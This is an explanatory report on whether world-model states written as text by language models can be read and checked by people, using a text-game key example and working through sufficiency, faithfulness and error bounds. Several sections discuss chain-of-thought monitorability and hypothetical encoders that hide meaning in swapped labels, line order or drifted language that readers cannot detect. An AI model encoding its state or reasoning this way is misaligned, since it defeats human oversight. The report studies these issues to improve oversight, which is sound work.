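# Textual world-model states: can people read and check a state written in natural language?

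## What is a world-model state written in words?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment responds to actions. Given a description of a room in a computer game and the command "open fridge", for example, it might predict a sentence listing what is inside the fridge. An agent with such a model can compare the likely results of several actions before taking any of them. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a control system an extra module for predicting its own future inputs, and to a 2018 framework by David Ha and Schmidhuber that made it influential in deep learning.

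Predictions often depend on things that happened some time ago, so many world models keep a running summary of the past, called the state. The state is an array of numbers in most systems, but in a few recent ones a language model writes it as text, which a person could in principle read and check.

"World model" is also used more loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, apply the term to a network's internal representation of the present state of the world, even if the network can't predict the effects of actions. They also say that good predictions alone are not enough to show that a network has a world model. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and they see little use in calling that table a model of the game.

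### A key in a drawer

A text game describes a place in words, accepts typed commands and replies in words. Suppose a player has taken five actions in one.

| Action | Observation |
|---|---|
| (start) | You are in the study. There is a closed drawer here. An exit leads east. |
| open drawer | You open the drawer. Inside is a key. |
| close drawer | You close the drawer. |
| go east | You are in the hall. There is a closed box here. Exits lead east and west. |
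| go east | You are in the kitchen. There is a closed cupboard here. Exits lead east and west. |
| go east | You are in the pantry. There is a locked chest here. An exit leads west. |

The history is everything the player has observed and done so far. The player is now in the pantry, and the latest observation doesn't mention the key seen three rooms ago. A player who had walked straight through without opening the drawer would be reading exactly the same words. This is called partial observation, because what the player sees at any moment reveals only part of the situation. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a generator of such games, gives nearly the same example, in which a player who finds a locked blue chest needs to know whether a blue key turned up earlier.

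One remedy is to give the model the whole history every time. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates terminals, websites and other software this way, predicting the next observation from all earlier observations and actions, without a separate summary. But the history grows with every step and mixes stale facts with current ones (the drawer above is open in one row and closed in the next). In a business simulation used in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the median history was 14,500 tokens (word fragments), while the median input to the step that works from a summary was about 2,300.

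A summary can stand in for the history if it is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that helps to predict a stated target. When the target is the next observation, the condition is

p(next observation | history, action) = p(next observation | state, action)

for every history and every action. Someone who has the state and the action would gain nothing, for this prediction, from seeing the history as well. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, adopt this definition and note that it is weaker than sufficiency for all future observations. The key shows how much weaker. No single action in the pantry leads to an observation that depends on what is in the study drawer, so a summary without the key is still sufficient for the next step. It fails four actions later, when the player has walked back through the kitchen and the hall to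 the study and opens the drawer again.

### The state as numbers

The classical summary is the belief state, a probability distribution over what the hidden environment may be like, given the history. Suppose the game's designer hid the key at random in the drawer, the box or the cupboard. The player's initial belief, listing the places in that order, is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Finding the cupboard empty would change it to (1/2, 1/2, 0), and seeing the key in the drawer would change it to (1, 0, 0). In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) track objects in simulated households the same way, setting the probability of each searched container to zero and rescaling the rest.

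More happens when the world changes out of sight. Let an unseen servant have a one-in-ten chance of moving the key from the drawer to the box during each of the player's three moves east. By the time the player reaches the pantry the belief is (0.729, 0.271, 0), because 0.9³ = 0.729. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the general rule:

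b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of situation s, T is the chance that action a turns s into s′, and O is the chance of then observing o. The denominator rescales the results so they add up to one. The sum carries the old belief forward, allowing for what the servant may have done. The factor O then corrects that belief using the observation. For example, seeing an empty drawer would move all the probability to the box.

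Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a properly computed belief state is sufficient, since more detail about the past would add no information about the present situation. They also warn against keeping only the most probable situation. A player who wrote down only "key in drawer" would leave out the 27 percent chance that the key is in the box.

Exact belief states soon become unmanageable, because even twenty movable objects and ten places allow 10²⁰ arrangements, each needing its own probability. Researchers therefore turned to neural networks that learn a compact vector from experience. The vector for the pantry might begin (0.82, −1.37, 0.05, …), with no entry reserved for the key. The Dreamer agents learned their behaviour from predicted sequences of such states. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict only the quantities that matter for planning, and in this way reached superhuman performance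 in several domains without being given their rules.

### The state as text

A textual state for the same moment could be ordinary prose:

> The player is in the pantry, next to a locked chest. A key is in the closed drawer in the study, three rooms to the west. The box in the hall and the cupboard in the kitchen are closed, and the player has not looked in either.

It could also be a list of facts:

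```
at(P, pantry)
at(drawer, study)       closed(drawer)      in(key, drawer)
at(box, hall)           closed(box)
at(cupboard, kitchen)   closed(cupboard)
at(chest, pantry)       closed(chest)
west_of(study, hall)    west_of(hall, kitchen)    west_of(kitchen, pantry)
```

P stands for the player, and each entry consists of a predicate, such as "in", and its arguments. Gao and colleagues use this form, and the TextWorld software stores its games in much the same way. For the cooking games in their main experiments, Gao and colleagues limited the language model to a fixed list of just under forty predicates. The list includes "sliced" and "fried" but not "locked", so the facts above describe the chest only as closed. A model working from them could easily predict that the command "open chest" will succeed.

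The prose version handles the lock but has weaknesses. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, observes that language models write free prose easily but that prose does little to enforce consistency or completeness, while structured facts are easier to track and verify. Wang and colleagues, from the same group as Gao, used a format in between for their business simulation. Their model writes pairs of labels and values and chooses the labels itself, so the key might appear as "key location: closed drawer in study". The values may include inferences not stated in any observation, such as a trend in a company's sales.

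Gao and colleagues call their states "textual belief states", which can mislead because the lists contain no probabilities. Each fact is either listed or left out, so a list could not record the 0.729 in the servant example. The term "textual state" can also mislead, because *CoMAP* (2026), which presents a method for training agents and world models together, uses it for the unsummarised observation history.

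### Encoder, transition and decoder

Getting from the history to a prediction takes three steps. In Gao and colleagues' system, one language model does all three, with a different prompt for each.

The encoder takes the history and writes the state, in this case the list of facts above. Its prompt calls for facts the model has seen or can confidently infer, and allows an incomplete list. The key can enter the state only at this step. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writing a textual state has to select and restate its contents, so it may leave out an important fact.

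The transition takes the state and an action and writes the next state. For "go west", it should replace at(P, pantry) with at(P, kitchen) and copy everything else. The decoder then turns the new state and the action into a predicted observation: "You are in the kitchen. There is a closed cupboard here. Exits lead east and west." Neither step has access to the history, a restriction that Gao and colleagues call strict mediation.

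The transition can look further ahead by running again on its own output. Two more moves west put the player in the study, and "open drawer" changes closed(drawer) to open(drawer). The decoder can now produce "You open the drawer. Inside is a key", if in(key, drawer) is still in the list after the encoding and four rewrites. The game engine makes the same changes by fixed rules. Côté and colleagues describe its rule for opening, which requires the player and a closed container to be in the same room and replaces the fact "closed" with "open". A language model that rewrites the whole list isn't bound by such rules and can lose or garble a fact. Wang and colleagues reduce that risk by having the model write only the changes, while an ordinary program copies the rest.

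### Why builders chose text

The simplest reason to write a state in words is that language models already work with text. In a text game, the observations and actions are words too, so one pretrained model can handle the encoding, transition and decoding without converting between formats. Gao and colleagues add that text can vary in length. A state needs two or three facts when the player has seen one empty room, but may need fifty after the player has explored ten furnished rooms. A fixed-size vector has the same capacity in both cases.

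Their last reason is that people can inspect the result. Anyone can look for the key in the list above, and a researcher with access to the game's internal records can check the list against them line by line.

One drawback of text is that it can't be trained the way numerical states usually are, by adjusting each number slightly in the direction that improves the prediction. No slight adjustment turns "drawer" into "box". Gao and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out many states and training favours those that lead to good predictions.

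A state that is itself text differs from a description of a numerical state. Kumar and colleagues use separate symbols for the model's internal representation and the readout that an agent receives. An agent can query their model for an object's location and get a list of containers ranked by probability. The probabilities are the state and the list is a report on them, so deleting "drawer" from the list would not change any later prediction. Deleting in(key, drawer) from a textual state, however, removes the fact from the only material that the transition and the decoder receive. The report is easy to produce in Kumar's system because its designers decided beforehand what each number means. The numbers in a learned vector have no such predefined meanings, so describing the vector in words requires an additional translation, which can be wrong. A language model that uses a textual state still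 computes with vectors within each step, but it passes text from one step to the next.

### The claim

Gao and colleagues conclude that strict mediation, together with their training method, yields "identifiable, interpretable representations whose quality is directly diagnosable from predictive performance". By "identifiable" they mean that predictive accuracy constrains what the state contains, which it does not do if the model can also predict from the history. "Interpretable" means that a person can read the state, and "diagnosable" means that the quality of the predictions is evidence of the quality of the state.

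The first half is about what a human reader would take the words to mean, and the second is about what information gets from the encoder to the decoder. The reader plays no part in the prediction. Suppose an encoder writes in(key, box) when the key is in the drawer and in(key, drawer) when it is in the box, and the decoder has learned to swap them back. Every prediction would be right, so no test of predictions, however long, would expose the swap, but a person who relied on the text would search the wrong container. A list in which every line is clear and true but the key is missing would not mislead the reader, but the model could not reliably predict what the drawer contains. A test of predictions four steps ahead would expose that omission.

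## What must hold before a textual state counts as transparent?

Swapped containers and a missing key are different faults, but either would be a reason to deny that a state is "interpretable". The word is also ambiguous outside research on world models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that researchers use it for several distinct properties and often don't define it at all. Some mean that a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability). Others mean that each part of the model has an intuitive explanation (decomposability), or that researchers understand how the training method behaves (algorithmic transparency). Still others mean explanations given after the fact, which can be useful without showing how the model works.

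A textual state has at most some of these properties. The largest model Gao and colleagues trained has 32 billion parameters, so nobody could work through its calculations by hand. Decomposability fits better if it applies only to the state, because a person could explain what each line in the list of facts means. But the text doesn't show how the network gets from one list to the next.

Without a specific definition of "interpretable", no experiment can show whether a textual state is interpretable, and claims about it have what Lipton calls a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton argues that anyone making such a claim should choose a definition and show that the model meets it. Li and colleagues did this for "world model", replacing a loose term with conditions that an experiment can check.

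In this report, a textual state counts as transparent if a person can read it, check it, and rely on it to show what the predictions depend on. To qualify, a state must meet seven requirements, each of which a researcher can test without settling what "interpretable" means.

| Requirement | Definition | Test | A failure in the key example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | A reader can tell what each statement asserts | Readers restate each line in their own words | The state records the key's location as "k7 dr- st3" |
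| Only channel | The history reaches the prediction only through the state | Keep the state fixed, change the history, and see whether the prediction changes | The decoder also receives the transcript, including "Inside is a key" |
| Sufficient | The state keeps everything in the history that helps to predict the stated target | Score predictions made from the state | The target is what the player will find in the drawer, and the key is missing from the list |
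| Accurate | The statements are true of the environment, or at least the history supports them | Compare each line with the game's records | The list has in(key, box), but the key is in the drawer |
| Used as read | Changing a statement alters the prediction in the way its ordinary meaning implies | Edit one statement and run the model again | Changing "drawer" to "box" has no effect |
| Expresses uncertainty | The text shows how sure the history allows anyone to be | Compare stated probabilities with frequencies over many games | The list has in(key, drawer), despite a 27 percent chance that the servant moved the key |
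| Checkable in time | The text is short and plain enough for a person to check in the time available | Time readers as they look for planted errors | The key is on line 412 of 600, and the reader has half a minute |

### Reading and checking

Most recent research on legibility concerns chains of thought, the text that language models write while working towards an answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model grade this text from 0 to 4 according to whether the user could follow it. Mistaken reasoning can still get full marks if it is easy to follow. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a very large reasoning model, judges comprehensibility by a broader standard that includes "absence of hallucinations". Under that standard, a low grade for a line such as in(key, box) could mean that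 the line is unclear or that it is false, and a person checking a state needs to know which.

Researchers don't agree on a test of legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) lists several rival definitions. One depends on whether an AI judge finds meaningless text, and another on whether a weak model can spot bad answers. The paper's own test is whether a weaker model can finish a problem when given the opening part of a chain of thought.

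*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a related test for people, called forward simulation. A person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. For a textual state, someone who has never seen the game would read the list of facts and the command "open drawer", then write down what the model will predict.

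Doshi-Velez and Kim also point out that the time available depends on the task. A decision at a hospital bedside has to be quick, while a scientist may have days to inspect a model's outputs. A researcher looking for bugs may therefore have time to check a fifty-line state that a player in the middle of a game does not.

Shortening a state does not always make it more transparent. Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 models by how well weaker models could use their chains of thought. The model with the shortest chains (686 tokens on average) came seventh, and the model that came first had the third-longest. If a state were cut down to in(key, drawer), the reader wouldn't know which room the drawer was in.

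### Plausible text and faithful text

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that had nothing to do with the prediction might be the worst possible case, because the judge would rely on it.

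Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge more than that wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help people without reflecting how the system reached its answer. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

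The sentence "A key is in the closed drawer in the study" is plausible simply because it is good English about an ordinary situation. It is faithful if the decoder interprets it the way a reader would. A faithful statement can still be false. Suppose the encoder wrongly writes in(key, box) and the decoder predicts a key in the box. The prediction is wrong, but a reader can see why from the text, and correcting the line would correct the prediction.

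Strict mediation guarantees that the decoder depends on the state, but not that it depends on the ordinary meaning of the words. Li and colleagues describe a network with a similar problem. One part of its internal representation contains a correct model of the world, but its output depends only on the other part.

The same could happen within a text. Suppose the encoder truthfully writes in(key, drawer) or in(key, box), but also puts that line first when the key is in the drawer and last when it is in the box. A decoder could learn to use the line's position and ignore the word. Every line would be true and every prediction right, but changing "drawer" to "box" would not change the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting any design as "inherently interpretable" before someone has tested it. They cite attention mechanisms, which assign weights to the words of an input. Some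 researchers regarded those weights as built-in explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

One test is to delete a statement from the state and see whether the prediction changes. Gao and colleagues use a version of this test in training. They score predictions by observation F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap between the facts in the predicted observation and those in the real one. A statement counts as necessary if deleting it lowers the score by more than 0.05.

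However, deleting a statement shows only whether it affects the prediction. In the state with swapped containers, deleting in(key, box) would make the prediction worse, so the line would count as necessary even though the decoder treats "box" as "drawer". Replacing the word reveals the swap. If in(key, box) is changed to in(key, drawer), a decoder that uses the words' ordinary meanings will predict that the key is in the drawer, while the swapped decoder will predict that it is in the box.

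Training could produce private meanings like this by accident. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers sets no limit on how far a model's text can drift from human language. In one of the paper's examples, a model's written reasoning confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

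Gao and colleagues' training offers some protection because it adds a small reward when the facts in the predicted observation also appear in the state that the decoder receives. The reward would be smaller if that state put the key in the box and the prediction put it in the drawer. But the reward doesn't require the encoder's own list to match, so the encoder could still write "box" for "drawer" if the transition changed it back to "drawer".

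### Requirements that come apart

Emmons and colleagues grade legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the model's answer. Coverage is close to sufficiency, but it concerns a human reader with the user's expertise instead of an ideal predictor. Under their rules, a text can have full coverage even if nobody can read it without translating it. To check that their grader could distinguish the two properties, they damaged good chains of thought in different ways. Putting the text into a computer encoding or an invented language sharply reduced its legibility score. Removing an important step reduced coverage and often left legibility intact.

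Models may also use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found that removing apparently nonsensical passages from chains of thought made models perform considerably worse. A state could therefore be sufficient even if people can't read it.

A textual state could also be sufficient but false, as the swapped containers show. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue that a text describing a network's internal numbers can contain enough information to recover those numbers and still be wrong about what they do.

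In the key example, the list without the key is legible and true but insufficient. Adding "The player has already looked in the box" would make the list legible but false, possibly without affecting any prediction. Gao and colleagues print a state that includes fried(cookbook), which is also legible but false. In a leaky model, the decoder might take its answer from the transcript even when the state is complete and correct.

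The servant example shows that a state can be sufficient without expressing uncertainty. The encoder could write in(key, drawer) whenever the player sees the key and then walks straight to the pantry, and the decoder could learn how often that line is right. The decoder's predictions would then have the correct probabilities, but a person reading the line would take it as certain. Adding "probably" would help only if readers knew roughly what probability the word meant. Doshi-Velez and Kim list people's understanding of uncertainty as an open research question.

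The requirements partly depend on one another. Nobody can check an illegible state, and a statement in a private code has no ordinary meaning for the decoder to follow. Some properties may also improve together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training models for faithfulness alone raised the legibility of their reasoning by an average of 1.5 points, while training for correct answers alone lowered it by 2.1. Meeting one requirement may therefore be weak evidence of meeting another, but each must still be tested separately.

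### What each test needs

A prediction score can measure only one of the seven requirements, sufficiency, and only for the targets that the researcher tests. It can do so only if there is no history bypass, meaning a route by which the history reaches the prediction without passing through the state. A low score is harder to interpret, because the state may lack the relevant fact or the decoder may fail to use it.

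An engineer can often find a bypass by looking at what the decoder receives, and can check further by changing the history while keeping the state fixed. Testing whether a statement is used as read requires changing the state instead. Measuring accuracy, or comparing stated probabilities with frequencies, requires ground truth such as a game's internal records. Without such records, a checker can at best compare the state with the history. Measuring how legible a state is and how long it takes to check requires human readers, although a language model can stand in for them once researchers have shown that its grades agree with theirs.

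Doshi-Velez and Kim's general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. They accept evaluations without people mainly where earlier human studies have validated the measure, or where a method is still immature. Gao and colleagues measure the ratio of the history's length to the state's, observation F1, and state F1, which compares the facts in a state with the true facts needed to produce the next observation. None of these measures involves readers. State F1 is also only a partial test of accuracy, because it penalizes correct facts that the next observation doesn't need. For example, while the player is in the pantry, a correct line about the key in the study counts against the state.

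Faithfulness is hard to test even once it is defined. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on how to explain these models, researchers can assess it only indirectly, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Partly for this reason, Emmons and colleagues chose to measure legibility and coverage.

A textual state under strict mediation is easier to test for transparency than a chain of thought, because a researcher can edit the text and rerun the next step. The researcher still needs some judgement to interpret the result, because a sentence like "the study looks recently searched" doesn't have clear consequences for what the player will find, as in(key, box) does.

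The results will also be a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfectly faithful explanations will probably never exist, and recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input. For example, a model might respond correctly to 95 percent of edits about where objects are but only 60 percent of edits about locks. Šekrst and Geld argue for requiring stronger evidence when acting on a wrong explanation would do more harm. Sixty percent might be good enough for someone deciding where to look for a bug, but not for someone who needs to know whether a real door is locked.

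## Why would good predictions show that the state is good?

Gao and colleagues use four propositions to argue that good predictions are evidence of a good state if there is no history bypass. Most of the argument is sound, but it has two limitations. Proposition 1, which infers a sufficient state from perfect predictions, can fail if the encoder samples its text at random, and the guarantee for long predictions covers only models that forget.

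Let h be the history, a the player's next action, o the observation that follows, and s the textual state. The letter p stands for the true probabilities in the environment, and q for the probabilities that the model assigns. In these symbols, the condition for sufficiency is

p(o | h, a) = p(o | s, a)

for every action and every history that can lead the encoder to write s.

An equivalent condition for sufficiency uses information, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. The missing information, I(o; h | s, a), is the average number of bits that the history h would add about o for someone who already has the state s and the action a. A state is sufficient exactly when this number is zero. *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* sets out these equivalent definitions and explains that, under any scoring rule, the best possible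 predictor needs only a sufficient summary.

A sufficient state need not be short. The complete history always qualifies, as Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. An encoder that copied the whole transcript into the state would therefore pass the test without summarising anything.

### An empty state with perfect predictions

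Gao and colleagues compare three designs, which differ in what the model can use when it predicts.

| Design | Encoder | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | None | q(o \| h, a) |
| Leaky | q(s \| h) | q(o \| s, h, a) |
| Strictly mediated | q(s \| h) | q(o \| s, a) |

The last row combines the transition and the decoder. If s′ is the state after the action, then q(o | s, a) is the sum of q(s′ | s, a) · q(o | s′, a) over every possible s′. The first three versions of Dreamer follow the strict design, but Gao and colleagues classify the fourth as not strict because it conditions on the whole sequence of past states.

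A leaky model can predict perfectly with a useless state (Proposition 2). To prove this, let the encoder write "nothing to report" after every history, and let the decoder predict from the history instead of that sentence, so that q(o | s, h, a) = p(o | h, a). Every prediction is then correct, but the state is always the same, so it contains no information about the history. Another leaky model might write an excellent state and get the same score, so we can't tell from the score whether a leaky model's state is good.

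The proof shows that an empty state is possible, not that training will produce one. But under strict mediation, an empty state would ruin the predictions. The decoder would receive the state "nothing to report" and the action "open drawer" whether or not the player had seen a key in the drawer, so it would have to make the same prediction in both cases.

By Proposition 1, a strictly mediated model's state is sufficient if the model's predictions match the true probabilities for every history and action. The proof is short when the encoder always writes the same state for the same history. If two histories, h₁ and h₂, lead to the same state, the decoder receives the same input for any action a, so the model makes the same prediction. Since that prediction is correct for both histories, p(o | h₁, a) = p(o | h₂, a). Knowing which history occurred therefore doesn't improve the prediction of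 the next observation once the state and action are known, so the state is sufficient.

This result concerns how the encoder groups histories and doesn't restrict the words it uses to describe them. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) proves that two sufficient representations with nothing superfluous are the same up to relabelling. Swapping "box" and "drawer" in the state is one such relabelling.

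### Two coins

A language model can also sample its text, so that the same history sometimes produces one state and sometimes another. Proposition 1 allows for this by averaging. It compares the true probabilities with the model's predictions averaged over all the states that the encoder might write:

q(o | h, a) = Σₛ q(s | h) · q(o | s, a)

The proposition is false for averaged predictions. Suppose a character in a game picks up either a gold or a silver coin, with equal probability, while the player watches. The gold coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the silver coin with probability 0.1. The player's next action is "toss coin".

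The encoder could write "heads" with probability 0.9 if the coin is gold and 0.1 if it is silver, and "tails" otherwise. The decoder then copies that word as its prediction. Averaged over the encoder's choices, the model predicts heads with exactly the right probabilities, 0.9 for gold and 0.1 for silver.

The state is still not sufficient. Someone who sees only the word "heads" can infer that the coin is gold with a chance of 0.9, so the true chance of heads is

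0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Learning the history would change that figure to 0.9 or 0.1. The history contains 0.531 bits of information about the toss. The state keeps 0.320 bits and loses 0.211.

The published proof has an error in one step. Gao and colleagues correctly observe that the encoder must give the two histories different chances of producing each state, but they wrongly conclude from this that histories with different implications can't share a state. Two histories can have different chances of producing a state and still both produce it. Here, either coin can produce either word.

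The counterexample works only if the next observation is uncertain given the history. If the history makes the outcome certain, the averaged prediction can be right only if the prediction from every possible state is right, because an average of probabilities equals 1 only when each of them is 1. Proposition 1 then holds even for an encoder that samples. Many events in a text game are certain in this way. For example, the history determines what the player will find in a drawer that nobody has touched since the player closed it, but not what is in an unopened cupboard.

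Gao and colleagues avoid sampling in their evaluation by using greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next word. Each history therefore gives one state. But greedy decoding also limits the decoder to a single observation, so the model can match the true probabilities only where the next observation is certain.

### Scoring every state separately

Proposition 4 is stronger, because it scores the prediction from each sampled state before any averaging. It uses log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the observation that occurred. Even an ideal forecaster who knows the history has some log loss, since the coins are random. The prediction gap, ε, is the model's average excess over that forecaster:

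ε = average of log₂ [ p(o | h, a) / q(o | s, a) ]

The average covers the histories and actions in the data, the states that the encoder samples, and the observations that follow.

The next step is to bring in p(o | s, a), the best prediction that anyone could make from the state and the action alone. It is the true probability averaged over the histories that lead to that state. The logarithm then splits into two parts:

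log₂ [ p(o | h, a) / q(o | s, a) ] = log₂ [ p(o | h, a) / p(o | s, a) ] + log₂ [ p(o | s, a) / q(o | s, a) ]

The average of the part containing h is the missing information, I(o; h | s, a). The average of the other part is the decoding error, which is how far the model falls short of the best use of its own state. (Mistakes by the transition count here too.) Neither average can be negative, so

ε = missing information + decoding error

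and the missing information is at most ε. The derivation relies on strict mediation, because p(o | s, a) is the best possible prediction only for a model that lacks the history. The leaky model with the empty state has a prediction gap of zero even though everything is missing from its state.

The coins show how the bound works. The figures in the last two columns are in bits.

| What the encoder writes | Decoder's chance of heads | Missing information | Prediction gap |
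|---|---|---|---|
| "gold" or "silver", correctly | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "gold" or "silver", correctly | always 0.5 | 0 | 0.531 |
| "nothing to report" | always 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| "heads" or "tails", sampled | 0.82 or 0.18 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| "heads" or "tails", sampled | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.254 |
| "heads" or "tails", sampled | 1 or 0 | 0.211 | infinite |

The figure of 0.254 bits is an average over the two words the encoder can write. When the coin is gold, the encoder writes "heads" nine times in ten, and the decoder then gives heads the correct chance of 0.9, so there is no gap. One time in ten the encoder writes "tails", and the decoder gives heads a chance of only 0.1. The gap is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9), or about 2.54 bits. Because this happens a tenth of the time, the average gap is about 0.254 bits, and by symmetry it is the same for the silver coin.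 Of that total, 0.211 bits are missing from the state and 0.043 are decoding error.

The last row is the counterexample to Proposition 1. Its averaged predictions are perfect, but the word and the toss disagree 18 percent of the time. Each time they disagree, the decoder has given the actual outcome a probability of zero, so the log loss is infinite. Even the best decoder for this encoder leaves a gap of 0.211.

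Scoring each state separately also fixes the proposition. If ε is zero, the prediction from every state the encoder might write must equal the true probability given the history. Two histories that can produce the same state must then give the same true probability, so the state is sufficient.

Under this bound, a small gap shows that little is missing from the state, but a large gap doesn't show that much is missing. The second and third rows of the table both have a gap of 0.531, but in one the state contains everything and the decoder doesn't use it, while in the other the state is empty.

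### From the bound to a measurement

To calculate ε, a researcher has to know the average log loss of an ideal forecaster. For the coins, it is 0.469 bits. A model that always gives heads a chance of 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit, so the gap is 0.531 bits. Outside a simulator, nobody knows the ideal forecaster's loss. The model's log loss is an upper limit on ε, though often a loose one. Subtracting the log loss of a good stateless model gives a closer estimate, but the result will be too low if the stateless model is imperfect.

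F1 scores can't replace log loss in the bound. Suppose the gold coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the silver coin with probability 0.7. "Heads" is the best single guess for both, so a model that writes "heads" in every state gets the highest possible F1 score. But the state doesn't record which coin it is, so the history would still improve the forecast. Gao and colleagues use F1 for both training and evaluation, so their results don't give a value for ε.

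The gap is also an average over the data. If a state loses one bit after one history in a hundred, the average loss is only 0.01 bits, even if that history matters most to the user.

Actions can also hide gaps in the state. Suppose every player in the data remembers where the key is and goes straight to it. The command "take key from drawer" then reveals the key's location, so the decoder can predict success even if the state doesn't mention the key. The bound would still be correct for those players, but the state would not be enough to predict what happens when someone tries the wrong container. Gao and colleagues reduce this risk by including random walks and failed attempts in their data, along with expert play.

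### The next observation and later ones

All of this concerns predicting the next observation. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that if an agent always sees the full situation, a summary that is sufficient for one step is sufficient for any number of steps. This may not hold when the agent sees only part of the situation.

For example, the pantry list without the key is sufficient for one step but fails four actions later. An encoder could omit the key from the state in every room except the study and still pass a one-step test at every point along the route.

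The encoder can do this because it rereads the whole history at each step. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, give a condition that prevents it. A summary that is sufficient for predicting the next step is sufficient for predicting the entire future if it is also recursive, meaning that each new summary can be computed from the old summary and the new observation. Subramanian and colleagues use the same two conditions for environments in which an agent acts, where the update also takes the action as input.

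The proof for two steps shows the idea. Let a₁ and a₂ be the next two actions, and o₁ and o₂ the observations that follow them. Then

p(o₁, o₂ | h, a₁, a₂) = p(o₁ | h, a₁) · p(o₂ | h, a₁, o₁, a₂)

Sufficiency means that p(o₁ | h, a₁) equals p(o₁ | s, a₁). After o₁ arrives, the encoder writes a new state, s₁, and sufficiency also means that the probability of o₂ depends only on s₁ and a₂. If the state is recursive, s₁ depends only on s, a₁ and o₁, so neither probability depends on the history h once s is known. The same argument applies to every later step.

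Shalizi and Shalizi also describe an algorithm that repairs a summary with this fault. It finds and splits any state whose histories lead to different states after the same observation. In the game, it would first split the hall state into "key in drawer" and "key elsewhere", because they lead to different states in the study. It would then split the kitchen state and finally the pantry state.

Ni and colleagues note that Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, don't automatically meet the recursive condition. Gao and colleagues name encoders that process the history bit by bit as a next step for their own work. They also say that sufficiency for many steps follows if the transition is accurate, which is right if "accurate" means that the transition produces the same state the encoder would write from the longer history. Ni and colleagues prove that a state that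 is enough to predict its next state is also enough to predict every later one. The state must also predict observations, because a state that always reads "nothing to report" predicts its successor perfectly while carrying no information.

A one-step observation score shows whether the new state supports the next observation, but not whether the transition kept the facts needed later. A researcher can instead score predictions several steps ahead. The derivation of the bound doesn't require o to be the next observation, so the bound also holds for an observation four steps ahead, with the sequence of four actions in place of a.

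### Long predictions and forgetting

Proposition 3 concerns predictions that run for several steps without new observations. In training, a leaky model has access to the real history. In a long prediction, the later observations don't exist yet, so the model has to use its own predictions of them. A strictly mediated model receives a state and an action in both cases. But in a long prediction its later states come from the transition instead of the encoder, so they may contain errors that were rare in training.

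To see how such errors build up, let Zₘ be the expected number of lines that someone would have to change to correct the model's state after m steps. Let η be the average number of new errors that the transition makes in one step from a correct state. Let L be the largest factor by which the transition can multiply an existing difference between two states. Then

Zₘ₊₁ ≤ L · Zₘ + η

If L is less than 1, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the expected error never exceeds η / (1 − L) when the starting state is correct. For example, with one new error per step and L = 0.5, the expected error stays below two lines however long the prediction runs. After nine steps, it could reach nine lines with L = 1 and almost 21 with L = 1.2.

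Gao and colleagues contrast the bounded case with stateless and leaky models, for which they derive error limits that grow geometrically. They acknowledge that strict mediation doesn't guarantee L < 1, which is a property of the trained transition. If L is greater than 1, the limit for a strictly mediated model also grows geometrically. These are all upper limits, so their growth doesn't prove that the errors themselves grow.

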